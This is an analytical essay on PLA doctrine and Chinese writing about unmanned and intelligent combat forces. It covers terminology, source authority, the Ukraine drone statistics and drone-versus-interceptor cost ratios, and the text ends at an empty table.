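# Unmanned and intelligent combat forces in Chinese military thought: from support role to lead role

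## What must a reader know about the Chinese military and its writings?

"Unmanned intelligent combat forces" (无人智能作战力量) is the official Chinese name for forces built around uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels with some degree of machine intelligence. They belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's army, navy, air force and missile force. Since 2022 China's leadership has told the PLA to develop them faster, and Chinese military writers increasingly expect them to move from supporting crewed units to leading the fight. How seriously to take that expectation depends a good deal on who commands the PLA and what standing its writers have.

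### Who commands

The PLA is the army of the Chinese Communist Party. Its highest body, which issues its fighting doctrine, is the Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party organ that Xi Jinping chairs. NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes a "CMC chairman responsibility system" under which even day-to-day defence matters go up to Xi. Of the six generals who joined the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains, so it currently consists of him and Xi. Zhang is a political officer, and Fravel points out in *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* that he made his career in discipline and personnel, not in operations or training. The Party raised him to its Politburo on 29 October 2026, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

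Below the commission, the reforms Xi launched at the end of 2015 separated fighting from force-building. Five theater commands, each responsible for a region, direct operations. The four services (army, navy, air force and rocket force) train and equip the troops. Finkelstein (2021), in *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*, calls the services "force providers" for the theaters. An air force drone unit facing Taiwan would get its aircraft and training from the air force and its wartime orders from the Eastern Theater Command. The military also has four support forces, including the Information Support Force, which was created in 2024 when Xi broke up the larger Strategic Support Force.

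In the PLA, a commander and a political commissar of the same grade jointly lead each service and each theater command. The commander runs military operations, while the commissar, a uniformed Party official, is responsible for political discipline and ideological instruction, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. At the Information Support Force's launch ceremony, the commissar gave the address instead of the commander, which Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) describes as symbolic. The US Army's T2COM (2025) credits the system with giving PLA units cohesion, but also sees a weakness in their unity of command that an opponent could target. Anyone who proposes letting machines make decisions is therefore writing for a military in which commanders share authority with Party officials.

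### Three stages of war, and three dates

PLA theorists divide modern war into stages. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, give the usual sequence. In mechanized war, machines replaced human strength, and the advantage depended on how far platforms could move and how much their ammunition could destroy. In informatized war, which began to take over in the 1990s, networks join the platforms together, and the side that gathers information and denies it to the enemy has the advantage. In intelligentized war (智能化战争), artificial intelligence takes over functions that people used to perform with help from information systems.

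Three PLA theorists, Wang, Bai and Yuan (2019), proposed a test for when one stage of warfare has given way to the next. Their article in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, *突出主要内容搞好战争设计* (roughly, "Design war well by stressing the main points"), considers the technology of the weapons, the organisation of the forces and the way commanders use them. They argue that technology changes first and matters most, but that a new form of war has arrived only when all three have changed in kind. By that standard, a big fleet of drones inside an old organisation is not yet intelligentized war. They judged in 2019 that war was moving into the advanced stage of informatization, with intelligent features increasingly visible. The government's defence white paper that year, State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), took much the same line, describing intelligent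 warfare as only "on the horizon".

China's official target dates are for broader military modernization, and no public text makes any of them a deadline for intelligentization as such. The white paper set 2035 for basically completing the modernization of the armed forces and the middle of the century for making them "world-class". In October 2020 Xi publicly added a nearer goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary. The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) interprets the 2027 goal much more concretely, stating that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year. This is a US assessment, and Beijing has not published it as a goal.

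In nearly everything they write, PLA theorists treat an army as a system and war as a confrontation between systems. "System destruction" means winning by disabling the key nodes of the enemy's system so that the surviving parts can no longer act together. The standard outside account is Engstrom's *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018). In teaching slides for the US National Defense University, Joel Wuthnow lists five component systems: command, firepower strike, information confrontation, reconnaissance and intelligence, and support. According to the theory, once the enemy's system stops working, the enemy "loses the will and ability to resist". Not everyone in the PLA is convinced that this holds at every level. Hu Jian had long worked on exercises, and his article appeared on the same newspaper page as that of Wang and colleagues. He reported that soldiers of the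 "blue" opposing force had told him the attackers could take out their brigade command post and still lose, because units of battalion size and below did the real fighting and could coordinate among themselves. Hu concluded that a theory which works for a campaign may fail in a tactical fight.

### One drone strike, told three ways

Discussions of autonomous weapons rely on three phrases to describe where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding a target, deciding whether to strike it, and striking. Suppose a drone must destroy an air-defence radar on a defended coast.

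With a **human in the loop**, the drone circles, its software picks out something that looks like the radar, and the drone sends a picture to an operator. The operator studies the picture, and the drone fires only if the operator orders the strike.

With a **human on the loop**, the same drone finds the radar and signals that it will fire in twenty seconds. It then fires unless the operator calls it off.

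With the **human outside the loop**, a commander tells the drone before take-off where to search, what type of radar to attack and which two-hour window to do it in. The drone then searches, fires and checks the damage without further human approval. The commander's decision is an advance authorisation, made hours before the strike and without seeing the target.

The middle case is the least stable because it depends on a working radio link and enough time for a person to judge, and an enemy will try to take away both. If the drone keeps its permission to fire after jamming cuts the link, the supervisor is in practice outside the loop, even if the manual classifies the arrangement differently.

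Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that Chinese writers' views varied widely across this range. One article appeared to keep humans in control of autonomous weapons at every step. Two other writers would have people deploy the weapons, choose targets, assign missions and define success, then leave reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment to the machines.

### Which texts carry weight

Chinese military writings differ in authority, but foreign commentary sometimes quotes a general's newspaper article as if it carried as much weight as a speech by Xi. The table lists the main kinds of text in rough order of authority, highest first.

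| Kind of text | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Party congress reports and Xi's speeches | The direction the leadership has set | How the PLA will carry it out, or with which weapons |
| Defence white papers | The government's position as it wants foreigners to read it | War plans, or weaknesses it prefers to keep private |
| *Science of Military Strategy* (2013, 2020) | What senior officers learn about strategy | Orders in force, or rules on machine autonomy, where the textbooks are close to silent |
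| Service newspapers | What units practise, and some of what goes wrong | Which unit it was, and how typical |
| PLA Daily theory pages | Which ideas officers may argue for in public | Whether anyone has adopted them |
| Military journals | The longer reasoning behind such ideas | Whether anyone has adopted them |
| State television | That a piece of equipment exists and that the Party wants it seen | How well it works in combat, or who controls it |

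The order is a rule of thumb. An official interview on state television can outrank a journal article because the speaker's office matters more than the medium.

The PLA's Academy of Military Sciences issued the 2013 edition of the textbook *Science of Military Strategy*, but China's National Defense University issued the 2020 edition, so a change in wording between them may reflect the different institution more than a change in thinking. Peter Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, describes a test that CNA's analysts developed for judging whether a PLA book is authoritative. Such a book is likely to have chief editors and an editorial committee instead of individually named authors, and its editors will have coordinated it across the relevant departments.

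The 2020 edition does well on that test. Wuthnow reports in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* that a drafting team under a deputy commandant of the university coordinated every chapter. He calls the book doctrinal teaching material, not doctrine "per se", though he thinks its authors probably had access to classified documents. The book has chapters on building up the army, the navy, the air force, the rocket force, space and cyber forces, logistics, the armed police and the reserves, but none devoted to unmanned forces.

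Service newspapers report more directly on what units do, but they obscure units' identities in ways a casual reader could miss. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025) reports that articles never give a unit's true designation, except for the army's numbered group armies, and that in 2025 they stopped printing even the five-digit cover numbers used in earlier years. A reader may learn that "a certain brigade" flew drones in an exercise, but not whether last month's story was about the same brigade.

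### The doctrine itself is secret

Outsiders cannot read the *Guidelines on Joint Operations (Trial)*, a text that would settle many arguments. The CMC issued the Guidelines in November 2020 as the PLA's first new joint doctrine in twenty years, announcing them with fanfare but not publishing their contents. Finkelstein examined 37 articles about the document and found that most repeated near-identical official phrases. The few real insights came from approved interviews, often with officers whom the press identified only by their office. One public remark relates indirectly to unmanned forces. The defence ministry said that the Guidelines underline the theater commands' responsibility for operations and for "the use of new-type combat forces", a broad category that also includes space and cyber units.

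Finkelstein adds that the PLA has no single word for "doctrine". It has separate terms for operations regulations, operational methods and operations laws, and foreigners use the one English word for all of them. Most of what English-language studies call Chinese "doctrinal writing" is published argument about what the doctrine should be.

Such arguments do feed into official doctrine, through a process that the PLA has recently tried to tidy up. Its Regulations on Military Theory Work took effect on 1 March 2026, again without a public text. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, reconstructed their content from official statements and PLA Daily commentary. Units are to report which problems need new theory, research bodies are to compete for the projects, and evaluators are to check the results, partly against data from exercises. PLA Daily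 justified the changes by complaining that some theorists set their own agendas, look for quick results and exaggerate. Hu Jian similarly wrote in 2019 that some new combat theories lost their shape as soon as troops tried them on the training ground. Since the PLA's own newspaper has these doubts about the PLA's theorists, foreign readers should not treat their forecasts as plans.

### What outsiders first made of it

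The 2021 CNA study by Pollpeter and Kerrigan shows what this literature was like before the leadership gave unmanned forces their present prominence. They searched six Chinese outlets for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare" and found 52 articles. The search covered the period from 18 October 2017, the day Xi told a Party congress that the PLA would speed up military intelligentization, to 1 December 2020. PLA Daily supplied 69 per cent of the articles, and authors from the Academy of Military Sciences wrote more than a quarter.

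Pollpeter and Kerrigan mainly found that the writers disagreed. Most of the 52 articles did not define intelligentized warfare. Human-machine teaming came up in 34 of them, and most writers kept people in command, firmly at the strategic level and more loosely at the tactical one. A minority expected machines to replace people altogether, because war would become too fast and complicated for the human brain. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of intelligentized war.

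Many writers in the sample insisted that humans will always be the "decisive factor" in war, and some took this directly from their Marxist and Maoist training. The claim is partly a profession of faith. This matters for reading later articles of the same kind, because an author can make the claim and still, a paragraph later, let the machine choose when to fire.

The other problem is credulity. One author repeated, from unnamed media reports, that the US military had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make Iraqi insurgents surrender, and that Russia had a "zombie gun". This is an extreme case and did not come from PLA Daily, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that these outlets are not research publications and often give technical questions little attention. Their search terms would also have favoured people already keen on the subject, and their sample closed more than a year before Russia's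 full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which led to a large drone war that everyone could study. The percentages describe what PLA-approved outlets printed in those three years and are a poor guide to how many officers agreed.

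## What are “unmanned intelligent combat forces”?

The phrase 无人智能作战力量 owes its standing to one clause in Xi Jinping's report to the Party's 20th congress in October 2022: 加快无人智能作战力量发展. The official English, which the Beijing Municipal Government prints beside the Chinese, is "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". The clause sits between a call for a larger share of "new-domain forces with new combat capabilities" and a call for coordinated use of the military's information networks. Xi did not define the term, and the clause does not indicate which machines he had in mind, how intelligent they should be or who would command them. PLA writers have since given differing answers to these questions.

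### How the wording changed

Before the congress, PLA writers used the term 无人作战力量, "unmanned combat forces", which lacks the word for "intelligent" and could include drones that were not intelligent in any sense. PLA Daily (解放军报, 2021) used it in an article on drone and counter-drone warfare to refer to uncrewed forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in the electromagnetic domain. The article's example was the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan sent reconnaissance drones, armed drones and "suicide" drones against Armenian air defences and ground troops.

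After the congress, the navy's newspaper, People's Navy, ran a series to explain the implications of Xi's new wording to sailors. One instalment, Zhao and Su (2024), in *Dominating the Battlefield*, is available in English from the US Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute. Zhao and Su start with ordinary drones, which had already become an important part of joint operations in recent wars. As artificial intelligence makes the machines more autonomous, "unmanned intelligent" operations begin to show advantages that earlier unmanned operations lacked. In this account, "intelligent" refers to a later stage in the development of the same force.

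That stage was still some way off. Six months after the congress, an article in PLA Daily (解放军报, 2023) on mixed crewed and uncrewed formations conceded that uncrewed platforms had low intelligence and little autonomy. Read literally, Xi's phrase would therefore fit hardly any existing force. It makes more sense to read it as a name for forces still being developed, which is how Xi used it when he asked for faster development.

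The Party's next major planning document was the *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), which set out guidance for the 15th Five-Year Plan. The Central Committee adopted it on 23 October 2025 and published it five days later. *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization*, by Arran Hope, editor of the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, traces the related term "new quality combat forces" through the document and the commentary around it. Hope found that the Recommendations repeat a line Xi had used in 2024 about joining "new quality productive forces" to "new quality combat forces", so that economic and military technology advance each other. In November 2025 Zhang Youxia, then a vice-chairman of the CMC, published a commentary on the plan calling for faster construction of 先进战斗力, "advanced combat power".

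By October 2026 PLA Daily was presenting unmanned forces under that last heading. In *怎么看加快先进战斗力建设* (roughly, "How to view the faster building of advanced combat power"), an explainer for a series on theory for the barracks, Long Xingang, Yin Yanxi and Sun Chan (2026) ask what makes combat power advanced, why unmanned intelligent combat forces matter so much, and why newer kinds of force must grow in scale. The leadership's 2022 phrase is thus still used unchanged, but as part of a larger scheme.

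Writers still sometimes leave out the word "intelligent". Seventeen days after that explainer, the same newspaper published *关注无人精确毁伤作战* (roughly, "A look at unmanned precision-destruction operations"; Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng, 2026). The article discusses swarms that organise themselves and keep fighting when links fail, which are about as intelligent as anything in this literature, yet it repeatedly uses the plain term 无人作战力量 ("unmanned combat forces"). This suggests that the PLA does not draw a firm line between the two terms.

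### Taking the phrase apart

无人 means "without people", and in military usage it means without people aboard. Long, Yin and Sun warn that a drone is not really unmanned, because the weapon is at the front and its people are behind the scenes. An "unmanned" force can therefore contain many people: operators, mechanics, data specialists, and officers who choose the targets.

智能 means "intelligent", and the phrase doesn't specify how much intelligence a system needs. A drone that holds its height in a crosswind has some machine intelligence, and so does one that picks its own target. A few lines earlier, Xi's report refers to 智能化 warfare, where the suffix 化 works like "-ized" in English. The official translation uses "intelligent" for both terms, while The Strategist's *Xi’s CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* translates the phrase as "unmanned intelligentised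 operational capabilities", adding a suffix that is not in the Chinese phrase. The same article connects the phrase with China's efforts to train drone pilots, which fits Long, Yin and Sun's point.

力量 is the hard part to translate. It can mean a force, forces or strength, and a writer in Chinese does not have to specify which. Xi's sentence uses the word three times, and the official translators treated it differently each time. They left it out of the item on strategic deterrence ("a strong system of strategic deterrence"), then used "forces" in the next item and "capabilities" in the item on unmanned systems. Nothing in the Chinese explains the difference between "forces" and "capabilities", since both items use the same term, 作战力量.

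The choice of English word matters because it changes what evidence an analyst would look for. If "forces" means units, the order calls for formations with commanders, barracks and a place in the chain of command, so an analyst would look for new battalions. If it means equipment, acquiring drones would be enough to fulfil the order, and the analyst would count aircraft and contracts. "Capabilities" means what the PLA can do, such as finding and destroying an air-defence radar without risking a pilot. A software update could improve that without adding units or aircraft.

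Of these readings, equipment alone is the hardest to defend from the PLA's own writing. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (roughly, "Striving to be first on the intelligentized track"), a PLA Daily commentary of 25 November, Zhang Xicheng (2026) calls smart equipment a set of scattered "tech ornaments" (科技摆件) if data does not flow, the parts do not connect and trained people are missing. He complains that commanders in some units with new equipment still plan by old habit and use intelligent platforms with a mechanized-war mindset. He adds that even an organised force with the whole system in place must train against a real opponent before it can fight with that system.

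"Capabilities" has a different defect. It blurs the distinction between 作战力量 and 战斗力, "combat power", which is what a force can deliver in a fight. The official English version of Xi's report also uses "combat capabilities" for 战斗力, in a passage in the same part about turning science and technology into fighting strength, so a reader of the English alone cannot tell which term Xi used. "Forces" is the better translation of 力量 here, as long as it means machines together with the people and networks that make them usable, and does not imply a separate organisation.

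### The neighbouring terms

Four other official terms overlap with this one, and people often confuse their English translations. The Chinese terms are easier to tell apart because the last characters of each show whether it refers to forces (作战力量) or the power they generate (战斗力).

| Chinese | Close translation | Other English versions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 新型作战力量 | New-type combat forces | "New combat forces" | Forces built on new technology, in the widest sense |
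| 新域新质作战力量 | New-domain, new-quality combat forces | "New-domain forces with new combat capabilities" | Space, cyberspace, deep-sea and unmanned forces, among others |
| 无人智能作战力量 | Unmanned intelligent combat forces | "Unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" | Forces built around uncrewed systems |
| 新质战斗力 | New-quality combat power | "New quality combat forces"; "new combat capabilities" | Fighting capability that comes from new technology and methods |
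| 先进战斗力 | Advanced combat power | "Advanced combat forces" | Fighting capability from every source, including theory, people and organisation |

In January 2019, Xi told a CMC work conference that the PLA should strengthen new-type combat *forces* and increase the proportion of new-quality combat *power*. The two terms are linked because the PLA builds the forces to obtain the power. In 2022 he again asked for an increased proportion, but this time of new-domain, new-quality combat forces, which planners can count, rather than of the power those forces produce.

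Long, Yin and Sun list unmanned forces alongside space, cyberspace and the deep sea as part of the new-domain, new-quality group. The list is odd because space, cyberspace and the deep sea are places where one might fight, whereas "unmanned" describes how. An uncrewed submarine would fit under two of the headings. Xi's 2022 sentence had given unmanned forces and new-domain, new-quality forces separate tasks, so it is safest to say that unmanned forces usually count as new-domain, new-quality forces and are important enough to be mentioned separately.

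New-quality combat power has the longest series of definitions, and Hope compares several of them. A People's Daily article in 2015 called it a "system combat capability based on information systems". This definition suits informatized war because it is about connecting the force, and a fleet of crewed ships and aircraft with good data links would meet it. In May 2024 PLA Daily explained the "quality" as informatized, intelligent and precise. In June 2024 the same newspaper defined the whole term as a novel form of combat capability developed through emerging technology and operational concepts, which is broad enough to include the tank in 1916. By December 2025 scholars from the Academy of Military Sciences and a political academy in Nanjing were describing it as "a key force for winning on the future battlefield", which is praise rather than a definition.

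The term became no more precise over those ten years, but the technologies people attached to it changed. The December 2025 article includes unmanned systems, brain science, brain-machine interfaces, bionic robots, smart munitions and decision-making algorithms. A claim about new-quality combat power is therefore not necessarily about drones, and official enthusiasm for the wider term is weak evidence of how much priority unmanned forces get within it.

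Advanced combat power is a broader category still, although Hope finds its relation to new-quality combat power unclear. Some Chinese articles equate the two, and others treat new-quality combat power as representative of advanced combat power. A November 2025 People's Daily article describes new-quality combat power as "leading and supporting" advanced combat power, and puts more weight on how well the military uses what it has. Long, Yin and Sun take this broad view. Their examples of advanced combat power include two that are not about unmanned forces. One is a Rocket Force sergeant with 24 years' service who has mastered every position on the launch crews of several types of missile. The other is the amphibious assault ship Hainan combining army, air force and Rocket Force intelligence into one picture during a landing exercise.

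Hope translates 新质战斗力 as "new quality combat forces" and explains in a note that the term has no settled English version. He follows translators who model it on "new quality productive forces", the standard rendering of 新质生产力, because he thinks the result is closest to the Chinese. Others, including the Chinese government, prefer "capabilities". Hope's choice preserves the deliberate echo between the economic slogan and the military one, but readers will picture troops when they see "combat forces", whereas "productive forces" is a Marxist term for a society's power to produce. Liu, in *Chinese military researchers zero in on AI-driven navy, space combat*, avoids this problem by using "new quality combat power" for Xi's concept.

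### Hard cases

A working definition needs three parts: nobody is aboard the machine that does the job; the machine does some of its own sensing, deciding or coordinating; and people and networks make it part of a fighting organisation. Six examples show where PLA usage does and does not follow this definition.

A swarm fits the term best. Wang Jun and Yan describe many cheap units that share out targets, change formation and fill the gaps when some are lost, with no operator steering each one and less need for instructions from the rear. Such forces are hard to count because they also want to scrap fixed groupings and assemble units on demand, so a swarm could be a force for one afternoon without appearing on any list of units.

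PLA usage includes **remotely piloted drones**, although a strict reading of 智能 (“intelligent”) would exclude them because the pilot may be doing all the thinking. Long, Yin and Sun illustrate the rise of unmanned intelligent forces with the drone war in Ukraine, where human pilots have flown many of the aircraft by video link. The 2021 term would clearly have covered these drones.

A **loitering munition** circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and is destroyed. Azerbaijan's "suicide" drones counted as unmanned combat forces in 2021. Long, Yin and Sun go further and include Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that they price at $20,000 to $50,000, against up to $4 million for the Patriot missile sent to stop it. The basic version of the Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch. A hypersonic missile also steers itself with nobody aboard, yet Long,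 Yin and Sun discuss China's YJ-21 and DF-17 under new-domain, new-quality forces rather than unmanned ones. Autonomy cannot explain this distinction, which is probably a matter of habit, since the PLA had missiles and a Rocket Force to fire them long before it had the term "unmanned intelligent combat forces".

A **robot dog** assigned to an infantry squad is equipment rather than a force, and the squad is still infantry. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, 2024) used the term intelligent unmanned *equipment* (装备) for a four-legged reconnaissance and strike robot that new students from the army's chemical-defence academy saw at the Military Museum in Beijing. The case is different once a unit reorganises around its machines. Long, Yin and Sun cite a brigade of the 82nd Group Army that paired crewed assault vehicles with uncrewed mine-clearing vehicles and reconnaissance drones, then worked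 out separate tactics for machines guiding crews, machines accompanying crews and crews covering machines. They include it in their account of unmanned intelligent forces, although soldiers ride in the main vehicles.

A **crewed jet directing drones** raises the same problem. According to the 2023 PLA Daily article, drones would need similar speed, altitude and manoeuvrability to fly as real partners, along with suitable weapons and enough autonomy to keep formation, avoid threats and carry out orders from the crewed aircraft without constant steering. The drones belong to the category and the jet does not, but nobody seems to have decided whether the formation as a whole does. Long, Yin and Sun place the air force's publicised trio of a GJ-11 drone, a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D electronic-warfare aircraft under new-domain, new-quality forces, as an example of systems working together.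 The practical way to count such a formation is to include the drones and leave out the crewed jets.

An **AI planning tool** with no vehicle does not count as an unmanned intelligent combat force. Long, Yin and Sun describe the US military using Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, against Iran to combine satellite images, drone video and radar signals and to generate target lists and strike plans. They say it acted as a "decision-maker", and they again class the example under new-domain, new-quality forces. Liu reports that PLA researchers discuss AI for command under new-quality combat power. The exclusion is reasonable because such a tool never had a crew to remove, but it leaves out much of what the PLA plans to do with AI. Asian Military Review's *China's PLA Reshapes to Deliver 'Intelligentisation'* lists four planned uses: autonomous weapons, data processing, faster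 decisions, and influencing an enemy's will. Only the first needs a vehicle. The boundary is also unclear, because Wang Jun and Yan include uncrewed command platforms among their unmanned forces, so the same planning software might count if it were installed on a drone that directs other drones.

In these cases, systems count as "unmanned intelligent combat forces" almost entirely because they have no crew, and how intelligent they are matters very little. A PLA article reporting growth in such forces may therefore be describing an increase in remotely flown drones, and is not by itself evidence that machines are making more of the decisions.

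### A force type and an organised force

It is also unclear whether the term refers to a force type or to a service (军种) or arm (兵种). A force type is a planning category and needs no headquarters. Planners can ask what share of the PLA it makes up, give it priority in budgets and training, and spread it across the army, navy and air force. A service or arm is an organisation with its own leaders, members and grade in the hierarchy.

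兵种 traditionally means a branch within a service, such as armour or artillery in the army. Since April 2024 it has also covered four free-standing arms: the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force, the Information Support Force and the Joint Logistics Support Force. According to Asian Military Review, these answer directly to the CMC and rank one grade below the four services and the five theater commands. Space and cyber forces are therefore both categories in a plan and arms with their own headquarters. Unmanned forces appear in Xi's report as a category, but none of the four services or four arms is an unmanned force.

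Xi's wording fits a category of forces better than a single organisation. He asked for a larger "proportion" of new-domain forces and faster "development" of unmanned ones, but did not order the creation of a new organisation. The navy could respond by buying uncrewed boats and the army by reorganising a brigade. The Chinese writers Long, Yin and Sun note that Russia announced on 12 November 2025 that it had formally set up unmanned systems troops, answering directly to the defence ministry and the general staff. They describe specialised units as a general trend but do not call for a Chinese equivalent. For China's own forces, they discuss getting the ratio of crewed to uncrewed forces right and grouping the two together scientifically.

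In June 2026, a few months before that explainer appeared, PLA Daily carried an article titled *以系统思维推进无人智能作战力量建设* (roughly, "Using systems thinking to advance the building of unmanned intelligent combat forces"). It opens by calling the effort a comprehensive and profound "systemic reconstruction" that involves military technology, operational theory, organisational form and ways of thinking. Of these, only the technology could be bought. "Organisational form" could mean a new arm, drone companies inside existing brigades, or mixed units like the one in the 82nd Group Army.

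## What would it mean for them to lead, and why do Chinese writers expect it?

Chinese writers often sum up their forecasts about unmanned forces in one formula, that combat will move from people first with unmanned support to unmanned first with people in support. Chen and Stewart quoted it in April 2025, writing for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research centre on Chinese air and space power. The formula doesn't specify what "first" measures, and the forecast can be modest or very bold depending on the measure used.

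The Chinese terms can also mislead an English reader. In PLA Daily, Wang Jun and Yan call unmanned platforms a 主战力量, a "main combat force", and Long, Yin and Sun call unmanned forces the 主角, the "protagonist", of the modern battlefield. Neither term means commander, and a tank division can be the main force in an offensive that a general directs from far behind it. Because the English word "lead" can mean either doing most of the fighting or giving the orders, readers can mistake a forecast that unmanned forces will do most of the fighting for a forecast that they will command.

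### Three meanings of "lead"

Suppose the PLA raids an airfield with four crewed jets and twenty drones. Drones make up 83 per cent of the aircraft, so they lead by share of the force. But all twenty might only act as decoys or carry cameras, while the jets drop every bomb.

If the drones carry most of the weapons and are assigned most of the targets, they have the main strike task, even if there are only six of them. The jets might still be indispensable, for instance because their pilots choose the targets.

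In the boldest version, crewed jets support the drones by jamming radars, holding off enemy fighters and relaying signals. The jets are the supporting force if the commander would cancel the raid without the drones but go ahead without the jets.

Most official language concerns the share of the force that is unmanned. Xi called in 2022 for a larger proportion of new forces, and Long, Yin and Sun repeat the call. A larger share is also the easiest goal to reach, since a navy could buy a thousand quadcopters for much less than the price of a destroyer, and most of its craft would then have no crew. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a review of Chinese expert writing from 2020 to 2024, found experts who went a little further and expected drones and swarms to supplement, "and even replace", many crewed platforms in combat missions. Drones that replaced crewed strike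 platforms would take over their strikes too.

Wang Jun and Yan have the main strike task in mind, which also fits an older body of writing. In *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (roughly, "The military impact of artificial intelligence as seen by the PLA", 2020), Iida Masafumi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies surveyed the PLA debate. He found writers who expected unmanned craft to do the central fighting while people withdrew from the front to decide strategy and command campaigns. In this view, people move up the chain of command rather than into a support role.

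Iida published in October 2020, sixteen months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so Chinese writers had reached the conclusion before most of the evidence they now cite for it existed. They may still be right, but people tend to be less critical of evidence that confirms what they already expect, as the war did.

Published examples of crewed units serving unmanned ones are much harder to find. The clearest is a small one, the 82nd Group Army brigade's tactic of having crewed vehicles cover uncrewed ones. Even there, Long, Yin and Sun describe the brigade's machines as the "eyes" of the crewed vehicles, which is a traditional support role.

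Air combat is a mixed case. CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025) reports that the China Aerospace Studies Institute examined several Chinese concepts for fighters and drones flying together, and that the crewed fighter was in command in all of them. It stays out of range of the enemy's weapons and sends orders to the drones ahead. The drones might fire every shot and take every loss, which would give them the main strike task, but without the fighter nobody would direct them and the raid would probably not go ahead. The Chinese experts CNA cites want to keep the pilot for combat experience, intuition, initiative and the "art of command", none of which they expect from a drone.

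Read literally, "people in support" goes beyond most of what Chinese writers have published. They mostly expect unmanned forces to be numerous and to do much of the striking, while people direct them from further away.

### The explainer of 12 October 2026

In a PLA Daily explainer for ordinary troops, Long, Yin and Sun ask, among other questions, why unmanned intelligent combat forces have become a "key variable" in winning future wars. They start with a 2026 state television documentary, *无人之竞* (roughly, "The unmanned contest"), about China's drones, ground vehicles and stealthy uncrewed platforms. They then argue that unmanned forces are no longer a dispensable "marginal supporting part" and are becoming a "battlefield star". They see several changes happening together: single platforms have spread into many domains, one country's lead has become a general race, lone sorties have given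 way to fighting as a system, and auxiliary units have become independent forces.

As evidence, they cite Russia's new unmanned systems force and Ukraine's statement that it has shared its drone experience with Australia, Finland, Saudi Arabia and others. They also note that Ukraine has been promoting its counter-drone technology abroad. The only battlefield statistic they give is that unmanned systems carried out about 80 per cent of fire-strike tasks in Ukraine. Their other example is the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, in which Iran's Shahed-136 drone repeatedly got past Patriot missiles. They attribute this to its small size, its resistance to jamming and the difficulty of identifying it. From recent wars they derive new rules of combat, such as the small beating the large and a blow at one point paralysing a whole system.

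The passage begins by presenting uncrewed forces as the new protagonist, but its last paragraph is about people and machines working more closely together. The authors advise the PLA to improve the mix of crewed and uncrewed forces until "1+1>2".

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so all the combat evidence its writers use comes from other countries' wars. Some of it does little to show that unmanned forces will lead. Russia's decision to form a separate force shows that Moscow thinks drones need their own headquarters, but a separate force need not be a leading one. The PLA's own Joint Logistics Support Force is a separate arm whose whole purpose is support.

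The explainer also contains a better argument for the forecast, although it uses the example to show that theory guides combat power. It recalls that the British theorist J.F.C. Fuller proposed in 1920 that tanks could win wars. The British military paid little attention, but Heinz Guderian put the idea into practice for Germany. Tanks had entered the First World War to help infantry cross trenches. By 1940 Germany had built divisions around them and reorganised infantry, engineers and artillery to keep up. Tanks had gone from support to lead in the boldest sense, which took about a quarter of a century and a new kind of unit. The example is weaker support for a forecast of permanent leadership, because, according to the explainer, the Soviet army used Mikhail Tukhachevsky's theory of "deep operations" to defeat the German method in the same war.

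### What the 80 per cent counts

Long, Yin and Sun introduce their figure with "according to statistics" and give no source. They also do not say what period it covers, or whether it refers to Ukraine's strikes, Russia's or both.

The explainer's figure is a share of strike tasks, so it measures effort. Two similar figures measure results achieved by Ukrainian forces. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in February 2025 that small tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. In January 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, put the drones' share of destroyed enemy targets at over 80 per cent.

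Drones' share of the shots fired can differ greatly from their share of the losses caused. If gunners fire 800 shells and drone pilots launch 200 drones in a day, and the drones cause 80 of the enemy's 100 losses, then drones account for 20 per cent of the shots and 80 per cent of the losses. An honest writer could report either figure. Credit is also hard to assign when a mine stops a vehicle, its crew runs away and a drone burns it an hour later.

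Ukraine's figures also partly reflect a shortage of artillery shells, which was one reason its army relied so heavily on small drones. An army with plenty of shells might have chosen a different mix. Watling and Reynolds also estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, small drones that a pilot steers by video, failed to reach their targets, though they were cheap enough for this to be tolerable.

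The 80 per cent figure is believable as a rough share of the damage that Ukraine's forces inflict near the front, but unsupported as a share of all strike tasks in the war. Even the narrower claim is strong evidence that unmanned systems can take over the main strike task. It does not show that crewed units now support them, or that machines have taken over the decisions, since people fly most of these drones.

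### The moped and the Patriot

In the explainer, Long, Yin and Sun also price a Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot missile at up to $4 million. At that top price, a defender who fires one Patriot at one Shahed spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker.

That calculation assumes that the defender fires one missile at each drone and has no cheaper way to stop it. The table changes those assumptions, using an illustrative price of $20,000 for the interceptor drone.

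| How the defender responds | Average spent per Shahed | Ratio if a Shahed costs $50,000 | Ratio if it costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
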